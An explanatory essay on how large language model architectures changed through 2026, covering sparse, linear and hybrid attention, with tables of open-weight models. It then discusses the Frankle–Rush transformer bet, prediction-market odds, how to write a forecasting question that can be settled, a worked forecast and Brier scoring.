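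In June 2026 MiniMax moved away from full attention again. Its M3 model uses sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers, and M3.1-Flash, from October, uses it in all 60. Sparse attention keeps every token in the cache but reads only the ones a quick preliminary search selects. A forecast in late 2025 that MiniMax would return to efficient attention within a year would have been right, unless it specified linear attention.

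IBM may also have moved away from hybrids. It promoted them in Granite 4.0, but its Granite 4.1 model with 30 billion parameters, from April 2026, is an ordinary transformer. The 4.0 family also included ordinary transformers, so IBM could have chosen this design for one model without changing its policy.

### Leading open-weight models in late 2026

The table combines two comparisons. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the designs of eleven high-scoring open-weight models in September. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* also covers later releases. A dash marks a figure missing from both.

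| Model | Parameters, total and active | Experts per token | Layers that handle earlier tokens | Cache growth per token in a long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | 16 of 896, plus 2 shared | 69 linear, 24 sparse latent | 33 KiB |
| Qwen3.8 (August) | 2.4 trillion, 95 billion | – | 3 linear for each full attention layer | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April) | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | 6 of 384, plus 1 shared | 61 compressed attention | 10 KiB |
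| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September) | 1.0 trillion, 42 billion | 8 of 384 | 60 sliding-window, 10 full | 50 KiB |
| Meta Muse Spark Open (October) | 816 billion, 42 billion | 8 of 256 | 46 sliding-window, 16 full | 64 KiB |
| Tencent Hy4 (November) | 770 billion, 49 billion | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | 78 sparse latent | 93 KiB |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra (June) | 550 billion, 55 billion | – | 48 Mamba, 12 full | 12 KiB |
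| MiniMax M3.1-Flash (October) | 428 billion, 23 billion | 4 of 128, plus 1 shared | 60 sparse | 120 KiB |
| K2-Horizon (September) | 375 billion, 23 billion | – | all full attention | – |

Raschka counts every layer, so his cache figures for the Xiaomi and Meta models are 350 and 248 KiB. The table counts only the layers that attend to the whole text, because a sliding-window layer's cache stops growing once the window is full.

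Every model in the table is a mixture of experts, but the companies use different kinds of attention. Tan and colleagues found the same variety in a longer list of releases. None of the 6 releases in 2022–2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 in 2024–2025 and 17 of 27 in 2026. Their definition of a hybrid includes models that only mix sliding-window and full attention, so these figures overstate the spread of recurrent layers. In Raschka's gallery, 31 of 138 models combine attention with linear-attention or state-space layers, but some of the 31 are retrained copies of others. Fireworks made Ember-1, for example, by retraining Kimi K3.

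All eleven models that Tan and colleagues examined still use attention to look up individual earlier tokens, although attention now appears less often within these models and requires fewer computing resources.

### What outsiders cannot see

These counts leave out the strongest models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about their designs. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the architecture. Unconfirmed accounts that year described the model as a mixture of experts, so OpenAI may have sold access to one well before Mixtral made the design visible in December 2023. Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts.

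OpenAI's release of GPT-OSS in August 2025 gave outsiders a rare look at the architecture of an OpenAI model. Sun recalls that the MiniMax team was "pretty surprised" by its structure, which alternates sliding-window and full attention. OpenAI had described a similar pattern in its 2020 GPT-3 paper, but rivals could not know whether the company had kept it.

Papers can also appear long after a company starts using an idea. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some generative AI papers for six months. When such a laboratory publishes a new method, its next model may already contain it. But companies rarely announce that they tried a published method and dropped it, so a company's silence about a method is weak evidence of whether it uses it.

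Open-weight models are probably a biased sample of the models that companies build. Their developers want other people to run them, which favours designs that common software supports and that need little memory. Many of the developers are Chinese companies with restricted access to the best chips, which gives them another reason to value efficiency. Closed laboratories with more chips and their own software might keep full attention for longer, or might have adopted a hybrid earlier because they can write whatever code it needs, and the open models are not enough to determine which.

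### From paper to adoption

The next table measures the time from publication to prominent open-weight models built by a company other than the inventor's.

| Design | Published | Smaller model | Very large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | Mixtral, 83 months | DeepSeek-V3, 95 months |
| Mamba | December 2023 | Jamba, 3 months | Jamba 1.5 Large, 8 months |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | MiniCPM3, 4 months | Kimi K2, 14 months |
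| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Qwen3-Next, 9 months | Qwen3.5, 14 months |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | September 2025 | – | GLM-5, 5 months |

The gaps depend on which start date is used. Robert Jacobs and colleagues described mixtures of experts in 1991, and linear attention for transformers dates from 2020, so someone could reasonably add 26 years to the first row and more than four to the fourth. The end dates are also late, because a company chooses its architecture months before it releases the model. Companies adopted all five of these designs, and including the many that no company adopted would make the typical wait much longer, or infinite.

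Within these limits, the spread of a design seems to depend more on the size of the model in which it has already worked than on the date of its paper. DeepSeek's two attention designs reached rivals' largest models within 5 and 14 months, after DeepSeek had used them in very large models and published the weights. The mixture of experts had also been demonstrated at a trillion parameters by 2021, but outsiders lacked the software, and probably the traffic, to benefit from it. AI21's quick adoption of Mamba was a poor guide to its wider spread, since Nvidia's largest hybrid did not come out until 30 months after the paper. One early adopter shows that a design can work in a product, but it is much better evidence that others will follow when a second, unrelated company builds the design into its main model.

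## Writing a forecast that can be settled, and scoring it

Jonathan Frankle has bet Sasha Rush that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the "state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing. The Manifold market *Is attention all you need?* reproduces this proposition and links to the bet's website, but one trader complained that the site had no details. The proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like", list the benchmarks or name a judge.

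Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, took the other side because he was interested in S4, an early state-space model. He had also prepared a talk on how the transformer had changed in five years and concluded that nothing important in its core was different. But in October 2022, in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022), he said "I think I'm going to lose this bet". He argued that companies planning very large training runs have to be conservative, and that chip makers would build for the transformer, making it even harder to displace. He said the bet was as much on the sociology of science as on language processing.

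### Why forecasters gave such different odds

On Manifold, people trade predictions for play money, and the price serves as the group's probability. In April 2026 the price put Frankle's chance of winning at 64%. Metaculus collects forecasts without betting. Its very similar question about language benchmarks, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), stood at 98% in October 2025.

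Two older questions help explain the gap: Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art) and Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), in which Matthew Barnett asked about December 2025.

| Question | Site | Forecast made | Time left | Chance of "yes" | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
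| The wager | Manifold | August 2025 | 16 months | 56% | 126 |
| The wager | Manifold | April 2026 | 8 months | 64% | 129 |
| Same date as the wager | Metaculus | October 2024 | over 2 years | 72% | 13 |
| Same date as the wager | Metaculus | October 2025 | 14 months | 98% | 19 |
| Start of 2026 | Manifold | December 2024 | 1 year | 68% | 55 |
| Start of 2026 | Manifold | December 2025 | a few weeks | 97% | 70 |
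| December 2025 | Metaculus | October 2024 | 14 months | 85% | 61 |
| December 2025 | Metaculus | November 2025 | a few weeks | 94% | 66 |

The wording of the titles can't explain the gap, because "Transformer-like" is looser than "transformer models", which should if anything make Manifold's figure higher. Aldred and elifland, who wrote the Metaculus question, probably modelled it on the wager, since the question's topic tags include a misspelling of Frankle's name.

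Uncertainty about hybrids could matter much more. A Manifold trader asked whether hybrids such as Jamba count, and got no ruling from either bettor. Another trader passed on Rush's view that a mixture of experts counts as long as the experts are transformers. (Taken literally, this excludes most of them, because experts normally contain no attention, but Rush's meaning is clear enough.)

Let h be the chance that the leading model is a hybrid, and c the chance that the bettors would accept a hybrid as transformer-like. Doubt about whether hybrids count lowers the chance of a "yes" by h·(1 − c). For this doubt to explain the whole 34-point gap, h would have to be at least 34%, even if the bettors were certain to reject hybrids. If h were 50%, c would have to be 32%, which seems low for a phrase as loose as "transformer-like".

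Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* does count a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components as something new. The model must also be clearly better than earlier ones in some important way and about as good at most tasks. In April 2026, 20 traders gave this a 27% chance of happening by the end of the year. The rule on hybrids evidently matters, but the extra conditions prevent a direct comparison.

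All these figures depend on very few people. The Metaculus forecast for 2027 rose from 72% to 98% as the number of forecasters went from 13 to 19. The wager's market has more participants, but only three joined between August 2025 and April 2026. Total trading grew from about 23,000 to 25,000 units of play money in that time, and every new account starts with 1,000. The 64% may reflect a few recent trades more than the current opinion of 129 people.

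Play money probably contributed too. Manifold's other market reached 97% only when it had weeks left to run. With a year left it stood at 68%, while Barnett's similar question on Metaculus had been at 85% two months earlier. Anyone who was sure in April 2026 that Frankle would win could have bought at 64% and made a 56% profit in about eight months. With real money at stake, someone would probably have kept buying until the price rose.

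The most likely explanation is that some traders were unsure how the bettors would treat hybrids, and nobody had much reason to correct the price. On the underlying question, Metaculus looks closer to the truth. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 all still use attention, and in July Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* described attention as central to every mainstream language model. But 98% seems too high, because the bet has no written rule on hybrids and the companies with the strongest models keep their designs secret.

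Barnett's question closed on 1 December 2025, and the evidence then pointed to "yes". Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, judged that models based on the classic transformer were still state of the art in text and code. He counted the closed models GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 among them. Barnett's phrase "transformer derived" is also broad enough to cover most hybrids.

### What a question has to specify

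A forecasting question that strangers can settle needs an object, a threshold, a date, a source and a rule for borderline cases. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) has nearly all of these. Its source was Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. The organisers specified which column they would read at about 5 p.m. Eastern on 14 November 2025. If models from two organisations tied for first place, the organisation whose model had the higher score would win.

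Architectures are harder to define than ranks. In Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model counts as a transformer if it passes information between tokens mostly through attention, which includes linear attention but not state-space layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 would therefore be a transformer and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra would not, although most of the layers in both are closely related kinds of recurrent layer. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary here, but people who disagree about the future of attention could still apply it and get the same answer.

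A threshold fails if it combines measures that can give different results. The Manifold question *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* combines benchmark results, use in products and research, and adoption by major laboratories, across four fields. Transformers might lead the benchmarks in a field while most products use something cheaper.

A single number avoids this problem but may not measure the event the forecast is about. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Marcus and Remmelt defined "crash" by revenue figures for three companies. One condition was that Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue would fall below $8.5 billion by the end of 2026. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, mostly to allow for fraud or turmoil at one company, which could trigger the condition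 without a general crash.

The source used to settle a forecast matters as much as the definition of its terms. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* defines "transformer-like" in detail but leaves the choice of the most capable model to its creator's judgement, so traders have to predict the creator's opinion as well as the architecture.

The Manifold market about the start of 2026 has a sensible rule for borderline cases. A recognisable transformer with modifications counts as "yes", while "no" requires a design as different from the transformer as the transformer was from recurrent networks. If the contest is too close to call, the market resolves "yes", because nothing has clearly overtaken the transformer.

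Published predictions are often much vaguer. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) surveyed alternatives to ordinary attention and concluded that they "will not compete in the frontier for the foreseeable future". In July 2025, Fichtl and colleagues found no model known to use an alternative architecture in the top ten of the Arena leaderboards, and only MiniMax-Text-01 in a top twenty. This evidence was specific, but the prediction has no end date. Moonshot and Alibaba have since built hybrids with over two trillion parameters, which could count for or against the prediction because Fichtl and colleagues also thought that leading models might adopt hybrid elements.

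A version that someone could settle might read:

> This question covers the ten highest-ranked open-weight models on Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard at noon UTC on 31 December 2028, counting only the best from each developer. Will at least five of them use linear-attention or state-space layers for at least half of the layers that pass information between tokens?

Rules for borderline cases would follow. The number of layers is taken from the published configuration file. Sparse, sliding-window and latent attention all count as attention, whether or not the model is a mixture of experts. A layer that runs attention and a state-space component side by side counts as half of each. If two models tie, the one with the higher score is used. If the leaderboard has closed, the question is void.

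This question is narrower than the original claim. It leaves out closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it measures adoption instead of quality. A forecaster should state these limits, because readers will otherwise assume the answer applies to all of frontier AI.

### A worked forecast for hybrid models

A forecast usually starts from a base rate, and choosing the comparable cases takes judgement. According to TubeGraph's summary of an interview, Frankle argues that a new leading architecture takes about a generation to find. The transformer came 20 years after the LSTM. One replacement every 20 years would give Rush about an 18% chance over the four years that remained in late 2022. But the LSTM led the field for only about four years, and one replacement every four years would give him 63%. A single past replacement is too little history to choose between these rates.

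Splitting a forecast into steps makes it easier to find evidence. Hybrids will probably reach the threshold only if they deliver equal quality at lower cost in a fair comparison, that gain holds above a trillion parameters, and enough developers adopt them.

In Google's audit of the transformer, 8 of 51 altered models beat the baseline's loss by more than 0.02. Taking that as the base rate for a real gain, the odds are 8 to 43, or 0.186. New evidence changes them as follows:

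new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the gain is real) / P(evidence if it is not)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. In the Nvidia-led comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, a hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 tasks. Suppose such a result had a 60% chance if the gain is real and a 5% chance if it isn't, which makes the ratio 60/5, or 12. Ai2, an American research institute, compared losses on different kinds of token and found evidence that hybrids do better on content words. This second result gets a ratio of only 2, because Ai2 is developing hybrids itself and its result partly overlaps with Nvidia's. The odds become 0.186 × 12 × 2, or about 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82%.

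The forecaster's own impression of the design should barely change these odds. If someone picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time, their favorable impression multiplies the odds by only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The expert panels tested on such pairs did no better than chance.

The second step works the same way. In the third step, three of the nine leading open-weight models of late 2026 would already qualify. Suppose that the developers of those three models each have a 90% chance of keeping the design until the end of 2028, and that seven other developers each have a 25% chance of adopting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five use the design at the end of 2028 is 47%.

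| Step | Measured starting point | Judgement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | 8 of 51 changes in the Google audit | Ratios of 12 (Nvidia) and 2 (Ai2) | 82% |
| Gain holds above a trillion parameters | 7 of 12 changes ahead at 3 billion parameters in the Tencent audit | Ratios of 6 (Moonshot and Alibaba scaled up) and 0.5 (MiniMax withdrew) | 81% |
| Five of ten developers adopt it | 3 of 9 leading models already qualify | 90% keep it, 25% of the others switch | 47% |

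Even the measured figures fit imperfectly. The two audits mostly tested small changes to the transformer, 3 billion parameters is far fewer than a trillion, and the nine models are not the Arena's top ten.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 31%. The answer could also be "yes" if developers adopt hybrids because rivals did, without a lasting gain. Giving this a 5% chance when either of the first two steps fails adds nearly 2 points, which brings the forecast to about 32%.

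| Changed input | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Base rate for a real gain of 6 in 19 (from the Tencent audit) | 36% |
| Ratio of 4 instead of 12 for the Nvidia comparison | 25% |
| Ratio of 2 instead of 6 for scaling up | 25% |
| Other developers have a 15% chance of switching | 17% |
| Other developers have a 40% chance of switching | 52% |
| Threshold of four developers instead of five | 53% |

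The result depends most on the 25% chance of switching, for which there is the least evidence. Signs of what developers plan, such as a mid-sized trial model with an unusual design, would help more than further benchmarks. Developers copy one another, so very low and very high counts are more likely than calculated.

Lowering the threshold by one developer raises the forecast from 32% to 53%. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore publish these different forecasts under the same headline about hybrids taking over.

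### Scoring with the Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

| Forecast | Score if Frankle wins | Score if Rush wins |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
| 64% | 0.1296 | 0.4096 |

Raising the forecast from 64% to 98% improves the score by 0.129 if Frankle wins and worsens it by 0.551 if he loses. The change improves the expected score only if his true chance of winning is above 81%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the true chance, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or by hedging towards 50%.

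One outcome can't show who forecast better. Suppose Frankle's true chance was 70%. Then 64% was the better forecast, but 98% would still get the better score seven times out of ten. Over 20 independent questions with the same true chance, someone who always said 98% would beat someone who always said 64% only about 11% of the time. It takes many more questions to separate forecasters whose probabilities are closer together.

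The questions also have to be independent. The wager, the matching question on Metaculus and most of the other markets about transformers depend largely on the same events, so scoring them as half a dozen successes would count the same luck or skill several times.

Fair comparisons use forecasts that people made on the same questions at the same time. Assuming that Barnett's question resolved "yes", the 85% forecast of October 2024 scores 0.0225 and the 94% forecast of November 2025 scores 0.0036, but the second group had only weeks left to predict. Metaculus' *Will large language models become the state of the art* (2023), about machine translation, stood at 98% and resolved "yes", for a score of 0.0004, but it had been open for less than three months.

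Rare events make low scores easy to get. If one paper in 100 becomes important, a forecaster who gives every paper 1% averages 0.0099 without reading any of them. Another forecaster might give 30% to five papers, including the right one, and 0% to the rest. That averages 0.0085, which looks hardly different. The usual remedy is to divide by the score of the base-rate forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / base-rate score)

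The second forecaster's skill is 14%, while the first forecaster's is zero.
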